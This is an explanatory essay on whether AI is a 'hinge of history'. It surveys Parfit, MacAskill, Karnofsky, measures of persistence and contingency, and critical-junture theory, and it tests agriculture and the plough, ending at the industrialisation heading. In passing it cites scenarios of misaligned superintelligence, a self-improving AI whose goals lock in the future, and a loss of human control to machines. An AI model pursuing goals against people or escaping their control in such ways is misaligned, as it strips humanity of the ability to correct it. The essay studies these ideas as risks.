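# Is artificial intelligence a hinge of history? What makes a technological transition pivotal for the long-run future

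## What is being claimed when AI is called a hinge of history?

The hinge of history hypothesis is that people now live at the most important or most influential time in history, counting the future as well as the past. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", and pointed to the speed of change over the last two centuries and to the power that people would soon have to transform themselves and their successors. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 he said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years may have to start here or nowhere, and he added that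 "We could blow it, we could end it."

Parfit never argued for this at length. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) observes that Parfit "simply asserts" the claim in his books while discussing something else. Parfit does give one short argument in the talk. A large asteroid or some other disaster could wipe out a species that lives on a single planet, and the danger falls once people have settled other planets, so the time before that is the critical one. None of the passages that MacAskill quotes mentions AI. Parfit also spoke of centuries, so the hinge could come after everyone now alive has died.

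Most of the people who take the hypothesis seriously start from longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future matter greatly when judging what to do now. The long-run future here means the course of civilisation over thousands to billions of years, and the view draws its force from how many people could live in that time. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. MacAskill calculates that even with only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives then counts the same as saving a hundred for certain. On MacAskill's figures, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million is likewise worth ten billion future lives, provided that the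 long future then follows. Whether such calculations can be relied on at all is disputed, and MacAskill concedes that nobody has a good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of good.

Longtermism does not imply that the hinge is now. MacAskill separated the two views in an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), because he kept meeting people who held both. Longtermists he knew generally gave more than a 10% chance to this century being the most influential ever, and many seemed to give more than 30%. He found this odd, since someone can care most about the far future and still think that its decisive moment is far off. In that case, it may make sense to save resources for the people alive then.

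Two more terms recur in the debate. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent world dictatorship would count, even if nobody died. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do.

### Danger and control

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that could support the hypothesis. One is the Time of Perils view, which he names after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that on many worlds life appears, intelligence evolves, and science then gives the inhabitants unprecedented power to save and to take lives. Some civilisations place limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. On this view, Earth's perils began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon add to them. If things go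 well, the perils end within a few centuries, when people have become wise enough to manage their technology or have spread to other planets. The philosopher Toby Ord defended this view in depth in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put total existential risk this century at about one in six. He attributed almost two-thirds of that to misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and with goals that conflict with theirs. AI is therefore the largest of several hazards in his account. Even if the danger is high, the present is a hinge only if the danger is higher now than it will be later and people can reduce it.

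The other worldview, which MacAskill calls the Value Lock-In view, holds that some generation may invent a technology that lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely, and so direct the rest of the future. He associates it with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In their version, an AI system becomes able to improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. From then on, its goals determine what happens to the accessible universe or, if people have managed to control it, their goals do. Bostrom called this "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails. A broader version, which MacAskill's 2019 post credits to the researcher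 Carl Shulman, doesn't require a sudden leap. In this version, the pivotal point comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or some advanced form of brainwashing.

The two views differ over what comes afterwards. A civilisation that survives Sagan's perils can still choose its whole future, whereas after a lock-in everyone may have survived but nobody may have the power to choose differently. The two dangers therefore need separate arguments, and someone who doubts that extinction is likely or that lasting control is possible may still fear the other.

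### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest popular case for AI as the hinge in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021). He begins by arguing that technology could eventually produce a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation, which might be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. Many people will accept this but assume it is 500 or 10,000 years away.

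Karnofsky thinks AI could bring forward the transition to an unfamiliar future by restoring a feedback loop. For most of economic history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas yielded more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because extra resources began to make people richer rather than more numerous. AI systems able to do research would restore it, since resources would pay for more AI systems, which would supply more ideas. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". If PASTA arrives this century, the transition will start this century, and people living then will have the opportunity to shape it.

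In the roadmap to the series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A companion note, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, distinguishes two senses of the phrase. In the more modest sense, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so it is their best opportunity to influence what follows. In the grander sense, the century matters most for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because civilisations with fixed values would go on to fill the galaxy for billions of years. If something like PASTA is developed this century, Karnofsky gives the first at least even odds and the second at least 25%. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives roughly one in three and one in six.

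Karnofsky says these are rough personal judgements on questions that have no established field of experts. He puts little weight on the superlative. He chose the phrase as a wake-up call, and thinks his general idea would still be importantly right if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. He has since gone to work on the AI company Anthropic's policy for scaling up AI responsibly, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *The most important century*.

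### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AI a hinge of history may mean any of the following:

- AI will change the world a great deal.
- AI will settle much of the long-run future.
- People alive now can do unusually much about how it goes.

AI could change the world a great deal without being a hinge of history. Suppose that by 2060 AI systems do nearly all of the world's research, medicine and administration, and that a visitor from 2020 would barely recognise daily life. Suppose also that governments, religions and moral ideas go on rising and falling as they always did, and that people in the year 3000 can still remake whatever they have inherited. Very little about the long-run future would then depend on what happened in the 2050s.

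Suppose instead that all the systems of 2060 descend from a single design, their builders carry its values into everything that comes later, and no one ever manages to replace those values. Daily life in 2060 could look exactly the same, but AI would have settled a large part of what follows. Finally, suppose the choice of values depended on some quirk in the training of one early model, which nobody at the time could have recognised as important. The people of the 2020s would then have been present at the decisive moment but unable to do anything useful about it.

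MacAskill illustrates this last point with a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future of the human race but was in no position to know it. In MacAskill's terms, that person lived at a "pivotal" time but not an influential one, because he measures influence by how much expected good someone can do with the resources and knowledge they have.

Karnofsky uses "most important century" to make the strongest of the three claims. He means that people living now have the chance to affect huge numbers of future people, if they can understand the situation well enough to find actions that help, and not just that significant events will occur. He calls this "a big 'if'" because many of the things people could do might make matters either better or worse. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, built his sceptical 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, around the same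 distinction between significance and influence. He asks whether the possibility that AI will match the agricultural or industrial revolution in its effects should influence anyone's behaviour today.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. If AI doubles the output of the world's laboratories, that is good evidence of change, but not of how long the resulting institutions will last, still less of whether a government or a donor could have influenced their direction. A claim about lasting effects needs an account of what would keep those effects in place. A claim that people can influence the outcome needs that account too, along with some reason to think they can tell helpful interventions from harmful ones.

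### What people were saying in 2026

The period claimed to be pivotal has been getting shorter. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries and Karnofsky of one century. MacAskill's chapter concluded that the hypothesis was quite unlikely to be true, but in 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought that reasoning from the details of particular technologies had predicted events better than his old assumption that broad trends would continue. He added that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did not share many of his new views.

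In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the turning point had arrived, usually calling it "the singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised that term in 1993 for the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). He meant that AI had begun to speed up science and technology so much that people would find it hard to keep pace. He cited AI-proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. These examples are evidence of change, but they don't show that the results will be permanent.

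Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made much the same claim as Clark, Musk in January and Altman in July, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". All these men have a stake in a company that builds the technology, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat but does not refute their claims. Kahn, an editor at *Fortune*, thinks that whether the singularity has begun may be a matter of interpretation, but he treats it as beyond debate that change has accelerated.

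Other statements from the same year come closer to Sagan's worry. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) wrote on 9 September that recent cybersecurity incidents had given "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". On 1 December, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Will Marshall (2026) warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. An irreversible transfer would be a case of AI settling the future.

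The sceptics deny different things. Stephen Messer (2026) accepts that AI will bring enormous change but rejects the danger. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary of 16 October, he dismisses talk of human extinction as a sales pitch and promises "the most magical age in human history". The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts the scale of the change. In an interview for The Knowledge Project's *Why AI Isn’t What You Think*, he called AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". His base case was that people will build new products around it for ten or fifteen years, "and then there'll be something else".

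## What would make a technological transition pivotal?

When Evans compares AI with the iPhone, he is judging the size of a change, as people often do when they rank technologies. Scholars who study turning points also consider how long the effects last, how easily events could have gone differently, and how much anyone could have done about them. A technology can score high on one of these measures and low on the rest.

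### The size of the change

In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with three other definitions and find all four somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's, for example, requires radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power" but sets no threshold for "radical". Karnofsky's is more specific because it names two historical events, but it doesn't specify which of their features AI would have to match.

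Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone begin instead with practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity qualifies because abolishing it now would cripple hospitals and trade and kill very many people. They then distinguish a change's breadth (how many parts of life it affects) from its extremity (how large the change is by the standards of its time). Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect on war and diplomacy but not on most of the economy. They use these distinctions to define a scale with three levels.

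| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical analogue | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain or sector | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Widespread AI surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them, automated decision-making in business and medicine |
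| Radically transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, so much that measures of human progress shift radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

The gap between the second and third levels is large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE to the late twentieth century, and both lines bend sharply upwards at the industrial revolution. Electricity and the combustion engine produced nothing comparable on their own. Economic historians do not agree on any single technology that caused the industrial revolution, so AI might reach the third level as a cluster of technologies.

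The scale is useful for sorting claims about growth and daily life, but practical irreversibility is a weak guide to the long-run future. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and is very unlikely to disappear, yet almost nothing important depends on it. Much depends on electricity, but democracies and dictatorships both use it, and it could support a very good civilisation or a very bad one. The definition also concerns only what people can undo at a given time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that later technology may change what can be undone, since one sign of their top level is that AI reverses social trends that had seemed practically irreversible.

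Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, come closer to the long-run future. They look for effects that many later generations would feel, and suggest counting from about 100 years after a decision. Four kinds of effect qualify:

- a change in the chance of a global catastrophe
- a change in the chance of premature human extinction
- a change in the chance that some important aspect of the world becomes fixed for an extremely long time
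- any other lasting change in how good the world is at every later point, such as the elimination of all disease

A change can be large without being pivotal. If AI speeds up science, some discoveries will simply arrive earlier than human scientists would have made them. Clarke and Whittlestone set aside the argument that faster development in itself matters to the far future, because they find it less certain. But they think a discovery that arrives early enough to prevent a global pandemic could have very long-lasting effects. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how long the effects last and what would have happened without the early discovery.

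### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill built his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) around three terms for judging the long-term value of an event. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines them mathematically. The analysis starts with an event and some feature of the world it affects, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of human civilisation. Significance is the average value that the feature adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the proportion of that time for which the feature would have been absent without the event.

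Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T its duration, given that the event happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to them, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, the difference in value that the event makes. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the second and third, so persistence is 4 and contingency is one half. Significance is the average contribution of the two extra periods, (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. ΔV is therefore 4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9, which equals the total that the extra periods add.

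Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, gives some everyday examples from Oslo. The benefits of city-funded flu vaccines and snow sculptures both last only a winter, but the vaccines matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones but would persist longer.

The contingency of an invention is easy to overlook. Suppose people use a technology for 10,000 years, but a rival would have invented it 20 years later if the actual inventor had not. Its persistence is 10,000 years. However important the technology was, the inventor only made it available 20 years sooner, so its contingency is 20 divided by 10,000, or 0.2%.

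When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues replace V and T with their expected values. They warn that this is not the same as averaging each factor separately, and confusing the two can produce a large error. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, a new institution lasts ten years and would never have existed without a certain decision. In the other, it lasts 1,000 years and would have existed anyway. Average persistence is 505 years and average contingency is one half, so multiplying the averages gives about 250 years added by the decision. The true figure is five, because the decision adds ten years in one scenario and none in the other. Someone who reasons that AI may have permanent effects, and that people may be able to change its effects, could make the same error, because the permanent effects may be the ones nobody can change.

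The definitions work best when the main effect of an event is to make something last longer. If AI made civilisation worse throughout but didn't change how long it lasted, ΔT would be zero, and calculating significance would mean dividing by zero. One remedy is to analyse a narrower feature whose duration does change, such as the dominance of a particular set of values. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative that defines significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V. In the four-period example, this gives 3.75 × 4 × 0.6, which is again 9. They don't insist on either version.

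In both versions, the calculation compares one event with one alternative. It can show that a decision in 1750 mattered a great deal, but not whether 1750 was an unusual time to make decisions.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists have worked on that problem at a smaller scale. They often trace differences between countries' party systems, welfare states and constitutions to brief periods much earlier. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints relax, so powerful people have more options. Their choices then start a process that constrains everyone who comes later.

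A juncture is critical for a particular outcome. A crisis may remake a country's party system without changing its form of government. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars often call a period of upheaval critical without saying what it was critical for. Someone who calls AI a hinge needs to say whether it is a hinge for human survival, the distribution of power, people's values or something else.

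Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points from critical junctures. If pressure builds up for decades until it passes a threshold, the change may come suddenly, but the outcome was already growing more likely and there was no short period in which choices mattered unusually much. They do include near misses, in which people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. Capoccia's own research on Europe between the wars covers both democracies that collapsed and democracies that their leaders' decisions helped to save. By the same reasoning, a nuclear crisis that ends peacefully can be a critical juncture, although the world looks much the same afterwards.

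Power, as well as chance, can decide which option a society settles on. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to favour one side, everyone else follows, so small accidents decide the outcome. In much of Europe, governments decided it. Paris introduced a rule to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere.

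Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture is. The probability jump depends on how much more likely the outcome became and on how close to certain it was afterwards. If P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability after the juncture, the jump is:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)

In their example, decisions made years before an outcome raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and decisions made hours before raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. The formula gives about 0.33 for the early decisions and about 0.05 for the late ones, so the early decisions count roughly seven times as much, even though they left the outcome far from certain.

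The other measure, temporal leverage, is based on the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen take the natural logarithm of this ratio, because otherwise events in the remote past would get the highest scores even if they had hardly changed the odds. A ten-year juncture that shapes an outcome a century later scores about 2.3, and one that shapes an outcome 10,000 years later scores about 6.9, so the score only triples when the effect reaches a hundred times further. In the framework of MacAskill and colleagues, an effect that lasts a hundred times longer counts for a hundred times as much, other things being equal. A longtermist would therefore think the logarithm gives lasting effects too little weight, though it suits scholars comparing events within one country's history. Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula only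 as an aid to thinking and do not expect historians to calculate scores.

Political scientists disagree about how much choice people have at such moments. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later review of the field, describes the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that a major shock magnifies small differences between countries' institutions and sends the countries in different directions. On this view, conditions before the shock explain most of the outcome. Capoccia thinks this can leave out too much, and cites Thomas Ertman's study of the British Reform Act of 1832. People had been demanding parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times. Reform came only after a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, and the choices of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington were especially important. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right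 about a given transition, people may have very little choice about its outcome, even if it determines much of what follows.

Anyone who claims that a choice mattered must have a credible account of what would have happened otherwise. The rules that Capoccia and Kelemen endorse for such accounts allow only options that people had and seriously considered. They also exclude cases where cause and effect are so far apart that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal. Claims about the next million years would normally fail this second requirement. To meet it, someone would have to show that the transition itself prevents later events from erasing its effects.

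### Widening, branching and narrowing

These measures all rely on probabilities, which are hard to interpret when history happens only once. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* takes an 80% probability to mean that the event happens in 80% of possible worlds. A transition can alter the set of possible worlds ahead in three ways.

A technological transition can make new futures possible. Rockets made it possible for people to live beyond the Earth, and nuclear weapons made it possible for them to destroy their own civilisation. A transition can also make history branch, so that events follow one of several paths, or narrow the range of futures that have any real chance of coming about. The same technology may do all three. AI might make a galaxy-wide civilisation possible and also determine what kind of civilisation it would be.

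A transition that only widens the range of possible outcomes makes later decisions more important, since later generations have more to gain or lose. The period when people invent a dangerous weapon may therefore matter less than the period when they use it or bring it under control.

A period is pivotal if it settles a large share of the uncertainty about the long-run future. An extreme case is lock-in, an event after which far fewer outcomes for some feature of the future have a non-trivial probability. That definition comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, calls it the best available. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, the winner's system of government might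 change many times, and the long-run future could still depend on which country had won. There is no sharp line between lock-in and a smaller reduction in uncertainty.

MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot. He measures this narrowing of outcomes as a fall in the expected variance of the future's value, and he thinks that variance will fall by about a third this century.

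Variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean, so it is high when very good and very bad futures are both likely. Let V be the value of the long-run future and X the way a transition turns out. A standard result in probability theory, the law of total variance, divides the uncertainty in two:

Var(V) = E[Var(V|X)] + Var(E[V|X])

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after the transition's outcome is known. The second is the uncertainty that the transition resolves, which depends on how far apart the branches are in expected value.

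Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with even odds. The mean is 50 and both possible values are 50 away from it, so the variance is 50², or 2,500. Now suppose a transition will go well or badly, also with even odds. The chance of the good future rises to 0.9 if it goes well and falls to 0.1 if it goes badly. The expected value is then 90 or 10, and the variance in either case is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100², or 900. The transition has reduced the variance by 1,600, or 64%. Some uncertainty remains, because a transition that went well is still followed by the bad future one time in ten.

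The settled share can be large only if the transition could go either way (contingency) and the difference between the outcomes lasts long enough to affect the value of the whole future (persistence). The formula accounts for both conditions. A country's choice of which side of the road to drive on, for example, can go either way, but if the expected value of the future is 50 on both paths, the second term is zero.

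Oddly, under this formula, one path can settle the future's value completely without lowering the average variance. Suppose one path leads to a future worth exactly 50 and the other leads to 100 or 0 with even odds. The expected value is 50 on both, so the extra certainty on the first path is offset by extra uncertainty on the second. The formula also can't show uncertainty widening on average. Someone who had always allowed for the invention of nuclear weapons, for example, would already have counted nuclear war among the possible futures. The widening appears only when one compares a world in which the technology arrives with one in which it doesn't.

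Timing also matters. If each of ten successive centuries settled a tenth of the remaining uncertainty, about 65% of the original uncertainty would be gone after a thousand years. That is almost exactly the share in the worked example, but no single century would stand out as the hinge.

### Influence

In the worked example, the future is worth 80 more on average if the transition goes well than if it goes badly. Raising the chance that it goes well by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × 80, or 0.8, to the expected value of the future. Even if nobody can shift the odds, the period is still pivotal because the transition settles 64% of the uncertainty.

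People can also have a lot of influence through a transition that settles little about the long-run future. Suppose the transition is already 99% likely to go well, with everything else unchanged. Because its result is nearly certain, it now accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the long-run outcome. But removing the last percentage point of risk still adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a good long-run future. A safety measure against an unlikely disaster can therefore be as valuable as one against a likely disaster, if each reduces its risk by the same number of percentage points.

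People also need to know which way to push. Suppose someone can move the odds by one point but has only a 60% chance of choosing the right direction. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 minus 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.16. At 50% the gain is zero, however much power the person has, and below 50% they would do better not to act.

MacAskill combines power and knowledge in a single measure, influentialness, which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. Investing the money to spend later doesn't count. He takes the idea from Philip Trammell's work on when philanthropists should give. In Trammell's basic model, the good that someone does depends on how much they spend, on how quickly the returns diminish as spending rises, and on a scale factor that reflects the opportunities available at the time. With the standard curve that economists use for diminishing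 returns, this can be written as:

expected good = s × x^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here x is the amount spent and η sets how fast returns diminish. The scale factor s is influentialness, which Trammell called "hingeyness". If η is 0.5, spending four times as much does twice as much good, and so does spending the original amount when s is twice as high.

Influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to discourage him from entering politics. That person would count as highly influential even if they said nothing. Influentialness also varies between people alive at the same time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may lack the opportunities that make a period influential for someone else, so MacAskill suggests applying Trammell's model to particular people at particular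 times.

In the worked example's terms, MacAskill's hunter-gatherer faced a gap of 80 between the branches and could shift the odds, but could only have pushed them in a random direction. People can also be influential at a time that isn't pivotal, and their influence could even be greatest in a decade when nothing seems to be settled. MacAskill notes that people who live before a lock-in may be very influential if they can shape the values of those who will be alive when it comes.

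MacAskill designed influentialness to help people decide when to spend money, and it suits that purpose, although the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has raised objections to it. As a description of history, it leaves a lot out. A low score doesn't distinguish between a period that settled nothing, one that settled a great deal that nobody could alter, and one in which people could have altered what was settled but didn't understand what they were doing.

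### Five tests

Nobody can calculate the value of the long-run future, let alone how uncertain it was when people began to farm. What the formulas can do for a real transition is show which facts to look for. A transition was pivotal if its effects lasted, could easily have been different, and were decided within a fairly short time. Size matters less directly, since a change has to reach important parts of life before it can affect the value of the whole future, but many large changes settle nothing. Whether people could steer is a further matter, and a transition can fail this test and still be pivotal. The questions to ask of agriculture, industrialisation, the internet and AI are therefore these:

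- Size: how much does the transition change the way people live, as measured by such things as output, population, health and the capacity for war?
- Persistence: how long do the effects last, and what keeps them in place?
- Contingency: could the transition easily have gone differently, or would much the same result have come about later anyway?
- Concentration in time: do the decisive events fall within a few years or decades, or do they stretch over centuries or millennia?
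- Ability to steer with foresight: can people alive at the time change the outcome, and can they tell which changes would be for the better?

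## Were agriculture and industrialisation pivotal by these tests?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class only two technological changes, the arrival of farming and of industry, as "production revolutions". Both easily pass the test of size. The other tests are harder to apply, partly because the first farmers left no written records and industrialisation is too recent to know how long its effects will last.

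### The spread of farming

About 11,600 years ago the climate settled into the Holocene, the warm and fairly steady period that still continues. Farming then began in one region after another. People at Jarmo, a village in the Near East, were growing domesticated wheat and barley about 9,000 years ago. Northern China had advanced farming by 8,500 years ago, and people in central Mexico domesticated maize about 6,200 years ago. At about the same time, people in eastern North America began to cultivate sunflowers, squash and other local plants. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, count about ten independent origins of farming. They think the best-studied centres were independent because each began with its own plants and had no farming neighbours at the time.

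Farming fed far more people from the same land. World population was probably a few million when farming began and perhaps 200 or 300 million by the year 1, though both figures are rough. Larger populations eventually brought larger political units. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, contrast the small groups of our distant ancestors, held together by kinship and reciprocity, with today's vast societies and their many complex institutions. The change was slow. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, dates the invention of writing, which made administration and contracts much easier, to about 3200 BCE, more than 6,000 years after the Holocene began.

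Individual farmers may well have been worse off than their foraging ancestors. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga 2024) links the invention of farming to more seasonal climates, and offers one theory for both where people adopted it and why they consumed less per head afterwards. Karnofsky guesses on his blog, Cold Takes, that quality of life fell noticeably and that more people came to live under intense hierarchy or in slavery. He can only guess, because most of the useful data go back no further than about 1700. Richerson and colleagues say it is debatable whether the switch to farming always damaged health, but agree that a diet of plants could easily do so until people learned to balance it.

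### Was farming bound to happen?

Richerson and colleagues argue that competition can spread farming even if farmers eat worse than foragers, because farmers can outnumber the foragers next door and take their land. The foragers can sell their land, take up farming themselves, flee, or fight "at long odds against a more numerous foe". Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet, because more productive ways of using land keep replacing less productive ones and people seldom go back. Reversals did happen occasionally, as in southern Sweden between about 2,400 and 1,800 years ago.

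They also have to explain why nobody farmed earlier, since people with modern abilities had already lived through some 30,000 years of ice-age conditions. A popular theory held that human numbers built up slowly until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues test this with the standard equation for population growth in a limited environment:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

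Here N is population density, K is the highest density the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. The ratio z = N/K measures population pressure. Solving the equation gives the time needed for pressure to rise from z₀ to z:

T = (1/r) × [ln(z/(1−z)) − ln(z₀/(1−z₀))]

A population that starts at 1% of what the land can support and grows at up to 1% a year reaches 99% in about 920 years. At the same rate, even 10,000 people in an Old World with room for 100 million would have reached 99% in about 1,400 years. Ice-age foragers must therefore have faced population pressure many times, so a slow build-up of numbers can't explain why farming began when it did.

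Richerson and colleagues think the obstacle was the climate. Ice-age air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. Rainfall was lower, and the weather was far more erratic. Sediments off the coast of California show that the water temperature swung by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade, and a group that depended on a few crops would have lost them too often. Richerson and colleagues can't say which of these conditions mattered most.

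Some peoples did without farming for most of the Holocene. The Jomon of Japan lived in settled villages and used huge amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but their first unambiguous crops appear only about 3,000 years ago. Most of Australia and much of western North America had no farming until Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues treat these cases as delays, which makes their theory hard to refute, since any people without farms can be counted as delayed. They have some evidence for this reading, such as the fact that people in California came to rely heavily on acorns after about 2,800 years ago, which suggests that they too were getting more food from the land.

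Ten separate origins are strong evidence that farming did not depend on any one person or people. If nobody in the Near East had started farming and it had arrived from China 3,000 years later, the delay would amount to about a quarter of the Holocene so far, but only 0.3% of a future lasting a million years. The steady climate was lucky, and there might have been no farming without it, but nobody alive at the time could have influenced it.

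### The plough

Even if farming was inevitable, people could farm in different ways, and some of the differences had lasting effects. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped ideas about the roles of men and women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after small children. Men in ploughing societies therefore tended to work the fields while women worked at home, and people came to see this division as natural.

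Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They took data on plough use from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. They matched these groups to 7,612 modern languages and used maps of where speakers live to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. Then they compared countries, allowing for differences in income, climate, suitability for farming, domesticated animals, and earlier economic and political development.

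In 2000, about 51% of women were in the labour force in the average country in the sample. The estimate implies that this share is 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in an otherwise similar country where nobody's did. For a more typical difference between countries (one standard deviation in plough use), the gap is 5.85 points. In countries where more people's ancestors used the plough, women also own fewer firms and hold fewer seats in parliament, although the result for parliament is statistically significant only after controlling for income.

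The plough may not have caused any of this, since societies that already kept women at home might have been readier to adopt it. Alesina and colleagues tested this using the fact that ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Which of these cereals the local land suited predicts who adopted the plough, and presumably has little to do with what people already thought about women. Estimates based on this difference agree with the simpler ones. They also studied the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, who grew up with the same laws and job markets as their neighbours. Those with ploughing ancestors held less equal views of men and women, and the women among them were less likely to have jobs. Families therefore seem to have passed on some of the effect as beliefs.

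This is good evidence of persistence, since many of these people live in economies where hardly anyone ploughs. It is weaker evidence of contingency, because whether people adopted the plough depended largely on which crops suited their land. The attitudes can also change. Alesina and colleagues note that Western countries became more equal in the second half of the twentieth century, even though Europeans had ploughed for centuries. Even an effect that lasts many generations may be very short compared with the long-run future.

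### How much industrialisation changed

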